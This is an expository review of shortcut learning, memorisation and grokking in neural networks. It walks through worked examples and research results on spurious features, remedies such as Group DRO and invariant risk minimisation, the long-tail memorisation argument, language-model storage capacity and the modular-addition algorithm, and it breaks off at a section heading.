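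The infrared classifiers relied on little more than the average chemical spectrum. When Oh and colleagues retrained them on images with every pixel replaced by the average spectrum, test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The same change lowered the stained-tissue classifiers' accuracy by more than 20 points. Without this comparison, the infrared result would have looked acceptable. The researchers also report that existing methods for improving robustness did not solve the problem.

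### A proof for the XOR task

Logistic regression has no hidden units, so the worked example can't show whether a network would build a more complicated feature while a shortcut is available. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses this question for a two-layer ReLU network trained with stochastic gradient descent.

Each input has d bits, coded as +1 and −1. The label is the XOR of the first two bits, −x₁x₂. The third bit is the shortcut and equals the label in all but a small share λ of examples. The remaining bits are random. In the terms of the previous section, the shortcut has degree 1 and the XOR has degree 2.

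The third bit, the shortcut, correlates with the label by itself, so it pushes the units' weights in a consistent direction from the start. Neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts the label alone, so a unit gets a useful push towards their XOR only to the extent that its random starting weights already combine the two bits in the right way. Both features grow exponentially early in training, but the shortcut has a head start that increases with the square root of d.

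In the next phase, the network uses the shortcut to classify most examples correctly, with increasing confidence. As the errors on those examples shrink, so does the gradient that would build the XOR feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when there are enough examples for the network to learn the XOR if the shortcut were absent.

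The proof applies only when λ shrinks towards zero as d grows. When the share of exceptions is fixed, the researchers give simulations and a simplified calculation for a single unit. In simulations with 100 bits and ten hidden units, some units learned the XOR when exceptions were common enough, while others kept the shortcut. In the simplified calculation, the shortcut first settles at a confidence of 1 − λ, much as in the cow example, and the XOR feature then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ). If the XOR feature starts at a strength of 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units of training time when λ is 10%, 59 when λ is 1% and 404 when λ is 0.1%. A training run of fixed length may therefore end before rare exceptions have had much effect.

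### What happens when the network memorises the exceptions

A large network can fit the exceptions without learning the reliable feature. Bayat and colleagues showed this by adding random noise inputs to the two features. Without the noise, the classifier first used the shortcut and later switched to the reliable feature, as in the calculation above. With the noise, it used the shortcut for the majority and recognised each exception by its own noise pattern. Its training loss reached zero, but it still failed on new exceptions. They also proved a version of this result for linear models, assuming the noise has many dimensions and gradient descent learns the shortcut faster than the other features.

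The worked example can show why this happens. Give each training picture a private input that is 20 for that picture and 0 for all others, like a speck of dust that appears only once. One picture in ten is still an exception. After very long training, logistic regression approaches, apart from overall scale, the smallest weights that give every training picture a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. The table shows how the score of an exception is then made up:

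| Training pictures | Shape | Background | Private input | Total in training | Score of a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.62 | 1.52 | 1 | −0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | −0.41 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.82 |

A new exception has no entry among the private inputs, so only the first two contributions count. With 100 training pictures, the classifier gets every new exception wrong despite perfect accuracy in training. Storing ten exceptions takes only ten private weights, but storing 1,000 takes 1,000, whereas a single shape weight serves every picture. More data therefore helps, but only because the private inputs stay the same size. If they grew with the square root of the number of pictures, the result in the first row would hold at every dataset size.

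*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2021) had described this difference in weight size, calling it geometric skew. Fitting a small group of exceptions individually takes smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset without the shortcut. The paper distinguishes this from statistical skew, which arises because training has a finite length. The cow example without private inputs has only statistical skew. The classifier would stop using the background if training went on for ever, but it takes about 10,000 steps just to get the exceptions right.

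To isolate statistical skew, the researchers started with data in which the shortcut did not predict the label, then duplicated some examples until it did. Duplicating examples does not change which weights are the smallest that fit the data, so there was no geometric skew. Networks trained on this data still came to rely on the shortcut and lost accuracy when it stopped predicting the label.

Researchers can look for memorised exceptions in real images by estimating how much a network's prediction for a training example depends on that example being in the training set. Bayat and colleagues did this for Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Their estimates were higher for birds on unusual backgrounds, as expected if the network had memorised them individually. Memorising exceptions is not always harmful, since some rare examples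 are worth storing.

### When more data helps and when it hurts

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to predict which feature a network will use at each dataset size. Imagine sending someone the labels of N pictures that they already have. You first send a rule for predicting the labels, and then the extra information needed to correct its predictions. The total length of the message in bits is

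L(p) + N·H(p)

where L(p) is the length of the rule p and H(p) is the average number of bits needed per label once the receiver has the rule. The prediction is that a network learns the rule with the shortest total message.

The rules below have made-up lengths and accuracies. The third rule identifies which camera took each picture and uses information about that camera's owner.

| Rule | Length of rule | Accuracy in training distribution | Bits per label |
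|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 bits | 90% | 0.469 |
| Animal's shape | 1,000 bits | 99% | 0.081 |
| Shape and camera | 10,000 bits | 99.8% | 0.021 |

With few pictures, the background rule gives the shortest message because the rule itself is short. Above about 2,300 pictures, the shape rule gives a shorter one, because it saves more bits on the labels than the extra 900 needed to describe it. Above about 150,000 pictures, the camera rule gives the shortest message. Its extra accuracy depends on particular cameras, so it may fail on pictures from new ones. The best dataset for robustness would then have between about 2,300 and 150,000 pictures, enough to rule out the background rule but too few to favour the camera rule.

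Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The reliable feature was the digit's shape. In one version, the digit's colour was a simple shortcut, and networks moved from colour to shape as the dataset grew. In the other, the images carried small watermarks drawn from sets of random patterns that differed between data sources. As the dataset grew, networks first relied more on shape, then switched to the watermarks once they had enough data to learn the patterns. When the colour was less predictive, the first switch happened with less data, and when there were more watermark patterns, the second switch took more data.

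Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. This is strong evidence for the theory on this task, but the predictions are not fully independent of the network, because the researchers estimated the length of each rule by training networks. They used data where only one feature predicted the label, and added up the extra prediction loss before the network had learned the rule. The length of a rule therefore measures how much data that kind of network needs to learn it. The theory uses these lengths to predict which feature a network will use when several are present, but it does not explain why one feature takes more data to learn than another.

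The theory also assumes that each rule uses its own set of features, so it predicts sudden switches. The trained networks, however, changed gradually and used a mixture of features around the switch points. The theory does not yet cover real tasks, which have many features that each partly predict the label.

### Is the optimiser or the architecture responsible?

In the worked example, gradient descent contributes to the background's advantage by making its weight grow five times faster. An optimiser that moved both weights by the same amount would reduce that advantage in the score from a factor of 25 to a factor of five. Rescaling the two features to the same size would remove it altogether, so the scale of the inputs matters too.

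A preference for simple functions can also arise without gradient descent. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study a learner that picks weights uniformly at random from the settings that fit the training data. Nobody could run this learner in practice, but every such setting is equally likely to be picked, so any preference for particular functions must come from the architecture. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can compute the right answers, while the learner uses a large network of width W and depth D. The error on new examples is then at most wdWD/n, up to constant and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples.

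A large network can implement a small one in an enormous number of ways, because most of the extra weights can vary widely without affecting the output. Functions that a small network can compute therefore take up a much larger share of the possible weight settings than functions that need the whole network.

Madhow and Wang prove this for new examples from the training distribution and do not discuss shortcuts. Their argument suggests that the architecture alone would favour the shortcut if both features fit the data equally well and the shortcut needs a smaller network. So the optimiser, the architecture and the form of the data can all favour the shortcut. None of these studies measures how much each contributes in a realistic network.

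### Features that do not predict the label at all

Networks can also learn features that are uncorrelated with the label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) traces this to how ReLU units learn.

Suppose pictures of cows and camels are equally bright on average, and a hidden ReLU unit responds to cows but not to camels. When the unit helps to identify a cow, gradient descent adds a little of that picture, including its brightness, to the unit's weights. Camel pictures would subtract about the same amount of brightness if the unit responded to them, but its gradient is zero for any picture where it outputs zero. Nothing cancels the brightness added by the cow pictures, so the unit gradually starts responding to brightness too.

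This does little harm while brightness stays in its usual range, because the rest of the network adjusts to it. But if new pictures are much darker, the unit may stop responding to cows. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues proved that this happens in a two-layer ReLU network but not in a linear one. They also trained networks to reproduce the internal representations of a pretrained model that handled distribution shifts well, but these networks handled the shifts worse. We should therefore expect less from methods that remove correlations between shortcuts and labels, because brightness has no such correlation to remove.

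### Training methods that discourage shortcuts

Group-robust training requires the user to label the groups in the data, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. The best-known version, Group DRO, makes the groups with the highest loss count more. In the cow example, if the exceptions counted as much in total as the ordinary pictures, the initial push on the background's weight would be exactly zero, while the push on the shape's weight would stay the same. But a network that has memorised the exceptions has almost no loss in any group, so reweighting the groups has little effect. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, such as a large penalty on the size of the weights, or early stopping.

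Last-layer retraining freezes every layer except the last, then retrains that layer on a small dataset with the same number of examples from each group. It assumes that the network has learned the reliable feature but gives it too little weight in the final layer. In the XOR simulations with many exceptions, separate units carried the two features, which supports this assumption. Where exceptions are extremely rare, the proof suggests that the earlier layer may contain too little of the reliable feature for retraining to use.

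Invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, *Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2019) trains on data from several environments, such as different countries. The method is designed to find features for which the same final classifier works best in every environment. Suppose a network must identify animals in photos, and the background predicts the animal 95% of the time in one country and 80% in another. The best classifier for the first country should give more weight to the background than the best one for the second, but a classifier based on the animal's shape can be the best in both.

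In practice, the method adds a penalty that grows if rescaling the classifier's output would lower the loss in any environment. A network that has memorised all the training data has almost no loss to lower, so the penalty almost disappears even if the network uses the shortcut. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) shows that, in a linear model, the method can also fail unless there are more environments than shortcut features. For a nonlinear model, the paper constructs solutions that keep the penalty near zero but behave like ordinarily trained models once the test data differ enough from the training data.

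Bayat and colleagues' remedy, memorisation-aware training, uses a network's predictions on examples it has not seen. Two helper networks each train on a different half of the data and predict the labels of the other half. While the main network trains, the method adds the logarithms of these predictions, adjusted for how often they are right, to its scores. In the cow example, a helper that relies on the background gives the right label a 90% probability on ordinary pictures and 10% on exceptions. The main network therefore starts with an error of 10% on the 90% of pictures that are ordinary and 90% on the 10% that are exceptions. The two groups push the background's weight equally hard in opposite directions, so only the shape's weight grows.

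Bayat and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, in two image datasets and two text datasets. These include CelebA, which has photographs of celebrities, MultiNLI, which has pairs of sentences to compare, and CivilComments, which has online comments to check for abuse.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
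|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Group DRO | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| Memorisation-aware training | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |

Only Group DRO used group labels in training, but all three methods used them in the validation data to decide when to stop training. Without any group labels, the advantage of memorisation-aware training over ordinary training on CivilComments shrank to 0.9 percentage points. Memorisation-aware training also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.3% to 90.4%.

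### Remedies when exceptions are scarce

Earlier tests of Group DRO and last-layer retraining often had hundreds of training examples in each minority group. Delzer and Bender (2026) used far fewer in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the shortcut was right for 98% of the images. This left eight training and two validation images in each minority group.

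In the simplest dataset, the task was to judge the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness was the shortcut. Ordinary training reached 100% on the training set and 97.5% on the validation set. On a test set with equally large groups, it scored 51.1%, and only 1.8% on the worst group. Delzer and Bender then applied several remedies to the trained networks, with these results for worst-group accuracy:

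| Task and shortcut | No remedy | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square's brightness; background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

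Last-layer retraining could learn little from the balanced dataset, which usually consisted of 32 images that the network had already fitted. The loss was therefore close to zero before retraining began. The follicle dataset had 93 images per group, and the network got only 81.6% of them right at first, which may be why retraining worked better there. Both older methods were at some disadvantage, because the inventors of last-layer retraining recommend using images that the network has not trained on, and Group DRO normally replaces ordinary training instead of following it.

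The method in the last column, counterfactual knowledge distillation, creates new training images. A generator alters each image until the network's answer changes, and a teacher checks whether the right answer has changed too. If the network classifies the altered image as "smiling" only because the watermark is darker, the method adds that image to the training set with its original label, "not smiling". This adds exceptions to the shortcut, of which the data had very few. But the teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the shortcut, so this method used information that the others lacked. Bender is also one of the method's developers.

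With two validation images per minority group, accuracy on each group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it hard to choose between versions of a network. On the smiling task, Group DRO scored 4.8% on the worst group with correct group labels and 40.8% with estimated ones. The researchers estimated the labels by plotting the images according to what the network had relied on and marking out clusters by hand, but four-fifths of the images assigned to one of the minority groups did not belong there. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the tiny validation groups.

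## When storing individual examples improves prediction

A network that memorises the exceptions to a shortcut can keep using the shortcut and fail on new exceptions. In other tasks, memorisation makes a network more accurate on new data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains how this can happen. Collections of images and text usually contain common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. If no rule predicts the labels of the rare kinds, a learner can only label them correctly by storing the examples it has seen.

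### The value of an example seen once

Suppose an app has to judge from a photograph whether a mushroom is edible. Half of all photographs show common species, which the app always gets right. The other half show rarer kinds, and the label of one kind says nothing about the label of another. For these, the app has a 50% chance of guessing correctly unless it has stored an example of the same kind. With 1,000 training photographs, the expected numbers are as follows:

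| Kind of mushroom | Share of photographs | Number of kinds | Frequency of each | Kinds seen exactly once in training | Accuracy gained by memorising those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 30% | 300 | 1 in 1,000 | 110 | 5.5 points |
| Very rare | 20% | 200,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.01 points |

A kind with frequency α appears exactly once among n training photographs with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. For an uncommon kind this probability is 37%, so about 110 of the 300 uncommon kinds appear exactly once. Together, those 110 kinds make up 11% of new photographs. Without memorising, the model would guess their labels and be right half the time, so memorising the single example of each kind raises accuracy on new photographs by about 5.5 percentage points.

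Memorising the 200 very rare kinds gains almost nothing, because they hardly ever come back. But the app has only one example of each of the 310 kinds, so it cannot distinguish the very rare ones from the merely uncommon ones. Its error rate on new photographs is 15.5% if it memorises all 310 and 21.0% if it memorises none. Memorising them all is therefore better, even though nearly two-thirds of those examples are almost useless.

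Some of the 310 photographs may also be mislabelled. If one in ten is, memorising them all still gains 4.4 points. Memorising a wrong label on a common species, however, can only do harm, because dozens of other photographs of that species have the right label.

Feldman proved a general version of this result. With correct labels, a learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of one-off training examples that it gets wrong, where

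τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the mushroom example, τ₁ is about 0.36/1,000. Feldman also calculated the cost for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are one-offs. If there are ten classes, a learner that does not fit the one-offs loses about seven percentage points of accuracy, while the lowest achievable error is about 15%.

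### Conditions for the argument

The argument holds only if enough kinds have a frequency of around 1/n. If all the rarer mushrooms were very rare, about half the training photographs would be one-offs, but memorising all 500 of them would gain only 0.025 percentage points.

It also applies only where no compact rule covers the cases. If a ring on the stem always meant that a mushroom was poisonous, an app that had learned this rule would classify the one-off photographs correctly without storing them.

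The learner never sees exactly the same photograph after training, so storing it helps only if the learner gives the same answer for other photographs of that kind. Feldman calls this coupling and proves it for linear classifiers when the kinds differ enough from one another. Feldman argues only that coupling is likely in deep networks, because they share some properties with linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

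Storing individual examples improves accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. In a country with different mushrooms, the stored kinds might never appear, or a stored edible kind might have a poisonous lookalike. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorisation may lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

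Feldman cites indirect evidence from differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the trained network. In one comparison, private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Private training usually also adds random noise, so reduced memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

Arpit and colleagues found that dropout can limit how well networks fit random labels with little loss of accuracy, which seems to count against Feldman's argument. Feldman replies that nearly all their regularised networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on test images. A gap this large means the networks were still memorising many labels.

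### Measuring memorisation

Feldman defines the memorisation score of training example i as

mem(i) = Pr[right on i after training with i] − Pr[right on i after training without i]

The probabilities are taken across training runs that differ in their random parts, such as the starting weights. If a network gets a picture right in 95% of runs that train on it and 15% of runs that leave it out, its score is 0.80. A typical picture scores close to 0 because the network gets it right either way.

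Averaged over all training examples, the first probability is the training accuracy and the second is the accuracy on examples left out of training, called held-out accuracy. The expected average score is therefore the expected gap between the two. A network with 100% training accuracy and 76% held-out accuracy has an average score of about 0.24.

Measuring the score directly would require retraining many times without each example, or millions of runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used a method that needs far fewer runs. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, giving each network a random 70% of the data. For each photograph, they then compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

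They also trained only the last layer on random subsets, using a representation learned from the full dataset. They found 38 photographs with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorisation must therefore happen before the last layer.

### Removing the memorised examples

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised photographs therefore contributed more to test accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though they included outliers and mislabelled images.

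If the long-tail argument is right, a memorised example should also help with a few similar test examples and make little difference to the rest. To test this, Feldman and Zhang calculated the same difference in probabilities for each test photograph, with and without a particular photograph in the training data. In CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training photograph raised the accuracy on a test photograph of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test photographs, of which 774 depended this strongly on only one training photograph.

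They then removed the training photographs in these pairs, which were at most 2% of the training set:

| CIFAR-100 test accuracy | Full training set | Without the influential photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All test photographs | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 affected photographs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The researchers had selected the 888 photographs for their sensitivity, so a fall on them was expected. Their share of the overall loss, 2.38 of 2.54 points, is more informative. It shows that removing the training photographs made little difference to anything else, as the argument predicts.

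Part of the effect comes from how the dataset was assembled. When a training photograph raised accuracy on a test photograph by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series. Memorising such photographs raises the test score but would help less with independently collected ones. However, the gain was smaller in more than 80% of the pairs, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

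Later work has kept the main idea and qualified it. The overview *SoK* (2023) stresses that many memorised examples have no significant effect on any test example, much like the very rare mushrooms. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) argues that memorisation can also help a network combine rare features, which Feldman's argument does not cover.

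### Learning a rule and storing facts

Many tasks require both a rule and stored facts. A language model can form "jumped" from "jump" by rule, but it has to store "went" as the past tense of "go". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study a task simple enough for them to calculate when a learner can both learn the rule and store the facts.

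Each input is a list of d random numbers. The rule multiplies these numbers by d weights, adds the results and labels the input +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. A share ε of the training examples are "facts", whose labels are chosen by coin toss, and the rest have the rule's label. The learner knows neither the weights nor which examples are facts. Its rule error is the share of new inputs on which it disagrees with the rule, and its recall error is the share of training facts it gets wrong.

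The learner cannot distinguish facts from label noise. Because a random label agrees with the rule half the time, the training set looks as if a share ε/2 of the rule's labels had been flipped. Unlike in a standard label-noise task, however, the learner must also reproduce the random labels. Learning the rule perfectly and nothing else would give a recall error of 50%.

Farné and colleagues first consider a linear classifier, which has the same form as the rule and no spare capacity for facts. They then consider kernel methods, which correspond to infinitely wide networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained last layer. A kernel K(ρ) measures the similarity of two inputs, where ρ is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for two different random inputs in many dimensions. Only two properties of the kernel then affect the results:

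μ₁² = K′(0) and μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The kernel's slope at zero lets the learner combine evidence about the rule from many examples. The extra similarity that an input has to itself can correct the answer for one training example with almost no effect on new inputs, as the private inputs do in the cow example.

The table shows both errors when 10% of the examples are facts and there are about 2.2 training examples per dimension. The figures follow from the equations for squared loss. λ is the strength of the regularisation, which penalises large weights.

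| Learner | Rule error, λ near zero | Recall error, λ near zero | Rule error, best λ for the rule | Recall error, best λ for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 22.9% | 19.6% | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| Kernel of erf units (a smooth step) | 22.1% | 0% | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| Kernel of ReLU units | 21.2% | 0% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Kernel with the ideal balance | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

The rule errors are high because there are so few examples. Even the best possible method would have a rule error of 20.1%.

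The linear classifier always has to compromise. The kernels have enough spare capacity to recall every fact when λ is near zero, but all except the last then learn the rule less well than they could. With squared loss, the rule error is lowest when

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² · (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The two terms on the left are added together, so the capacity for storing facts has the same effect on the rule as regularisation. When ε is 10%, μ⋆² has to be 0.94 times μ₁² to make further regularisation unnecessary. The ratio is only 0.36 for ReLU units and 0.09 for erf units. These kernels need a positive λ to minimise the rule error, but then they fail to recall some of the facts. If the ratio is too high, the learner recalls every fact but learns the rule less well, and no positive λ can correct this. The ideal ratio increases with the share of facts, reaching 5.3 when half the examples are facts.

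With hinge loss, another common loss for classifiers, no kernel achieves both the best rule error and perfect recall, though some come close. All these learners improve with more data, but slowly. With squared loss, quadrupling the number of examples eventually halves the rule error, whereas the best possible method would cut it to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match that rate and still recall the facts.

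A network with spare capacity can still fail to learn the rule. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* that, for almost any data distribution they considered, some network with roughly √N weights fits all N training examples but does not generalise. They constructed these networks mathematically, so the result does not show how often gradient descent finds one.

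Farné and colleagues also tested networks that learn their own features. They used 6,144 CIFAR10 photographs, with correctly labelled cats and dogs as the rule and 1,228 randomly labelled cars as the facts. After training each network, they froze its features and refitted the last layer with different amounts of regularisation. With a two-layer network, the last layer that was most accurate on new cats and dogs still failed to recall some of the car labels. With a four-layer network, the most accurate last layer recalled all 1,228. The experiment does not show that depth caused the difference. Cars also look very different from cats and dogs, which may make it easier to keep the facts separate from the rule.

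### How much a language model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage capacity by training small GPT-style transformers on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits. Because the sequences have no pattern to learn, the number of bits saved by using a trained model to encode them measures how much the model has memorised.

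The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

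The capacity per weight varies across settings. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted the method to small transformers that learned random labels for short equations, and measured about 0.785 bits per weight.

A model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues mention a 2024 model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. Text can be compressed, and capacity was measured in much smaller models, but the difference is too large for such a model to have stored most of its training text word for word.

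Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text, where a model can use patterns instead of stored details. The loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. This is known as double descent. The loss may fall because a model without room for every example has to save space by using what the examples have in common. Models don't always have to run out of room first, since Song and Ye found that small transformers could learn an arithmetic rule straight away despite having room to memorise the training set. Whether a model memorises or learns the rule also depends on how quickly training reaches each solution.

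Models trained on the largest text datasets could still complete some training passages from their opening words, but they completed passages outside their training data about as often. A correct completion is therefore not enough to show that a model memorised the passage. The researchers had removed duplicates from the text and measured averages, so this result does not rule out that models store passages that appear many times or a few unusual ones.

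## How stored answers and general rules compete during training

When a short rule gives every right answer, a network with enough capacity can fit its training set either by storing the answers or by computing them. Modular arithmetic has become the standard task for studying which happens. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 = 37. Researchers can test a network on every possible input, and they know which function it should compute.

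### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks of this kind. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training examples while doing badly on held-out ones. Much later in training, held-out accuracy rose sharply.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this effect in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on a random 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network soon fitted the whole training set, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. Training included weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without any regularisation, their networks did not show this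 delayed rise in accuracy.

Grokking is a matter of held-out accuracy, not of changed data, because the training and test pairs come from the same distribution.

### The algorithm inside the network

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It converts each number to an angle, so adding numbers becomes adding angles. This works because adding a full turn leaves an angle unchanged, just as adding a multiple of 113 leaves the answer unchanged.

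The network uses several frequencies, which determine how far the angle moves when a number goes up by one. At frequency k, the number n corresponds to n·k/113 of a full turn. With k = 14, the network computes 100 + 50 as follows:

1. The first layer looks up the angle for each number. For 100 this is 1,400/113 turns, or 140.2° after dropping 12 full turns. For 50 it is 70.1°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and 0.341 and 0.940 for 50.
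2. The middle layers multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The cosine is (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, and the sine is (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504. These belong to an angle of 210.3°.
3. The last layer compares this angle with the angle of every possible answer c. The score of c is the cosine of the difference between the two angles. The angle for 37 is also 210.3°, so 37 scores 1, the highest possible value.

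One frequency is not enough to make the answer clear. At k = 14, the number 45 has an angle only 3.2° away from that of 37, so it scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. Here are the scores for four candidate answers, giving each frequency the same weight:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
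| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 53 and 21, which tie. The gap in score depends only on the difference between a candidate and the correct answer, so the method works equally well for all 12,769 pairs, including those left out of training.

The evidence that the network uses this algorithm is strong. A weighted sum of these cosine scores accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Its performance improved slightly when they removed all the others instead.

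Knowing the frequencies also let them measure the algorithm's strength throughout training. The algorithm grew steadily stronger while accuracy on the held-out pairs was still low. Accuracy rose sharply only later, while weight decay was removing the stored answers. For a long time the network contained both solutions, and the stored answers were still strong enough to spoil its output on new pairs.

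### Why the cheaper solution wins

Training continues to change a network after it gets every training answer right, because the loss also depends on confidence and keeps falling as the right answer's lead over the other answers grows. Larger weights increase this lead, but weight decay keeps the weights small. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that whether the network ends up storing answers or using a general rule depends on which is more efficient, meaning which produces a larger lead with weights of the same total size. Each extra training example makes the stored solution less efficient, because the network has to store one more answer, but it doesn't change the efficiency of the rule, which already covers the new example.

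A simple cost model shows what follows. Let a solution's cost, q, be the size of the weights it needs per unit of lead. Suppose that storing N answers costs cN, and that the rule costs A however many examples there are. The rule is then cheaper when cN > A, so the critical dataset size is

N* = A/c

With the invented values c = 0.5 and A = 1,000, it is 2,000 examples.

To see how this affects training, let s be the lead. For a confident network, the prediction loss is roughly e^(−s). If α is the strength of weight decay, the total loss is e^(−s) + αqs. It is lowest when s = log(1/(αq)), where it equals αq·(1 + log(1/(αq))). With α set to one millionth, the two solutions compare as follows:

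| Training examples | Cost of storing | Cost of the rule | Lowest loss by storing | Lowest loss with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 1,000 | 0.0023 | 0.0079 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0079 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0079 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.0144 | 0.0079 |

With 4,000 examples, both solutions get every training answer right, but switching from storage to the rule cuts the loss by almost half. With 1,000 examples, switching would raise the loss. Changing α affects all the losses but not the crossover, because the solution with the lower q has the lower loss as long as αq is below 1.

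For the test loss to fall later than the training loss, the rule must be more efficient than storing the answers and also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with a ready-made version of each solution, whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. When they made the rule less efficient than storage, the test loss never fell. When gradient descent could strengthen both equally fast, the test loss fell along with the training loss. Grokking appeared only when the rule was both more efficient and slower to learn.

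The researchers then measured how large the weights had to be for storage and for the rule in real transformers that added modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, so the researchers used these to measure storage. To measure the rule, they used networks that had trained on large datasets and relied almost entirely on the angle method. For the same lead, storage needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the rule needed weights of the same size at every dataset size. These weight sizes varied considerably between random starts, so the critical dataset size is not exactly the same in every run.

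### Losing a rule by training on less data

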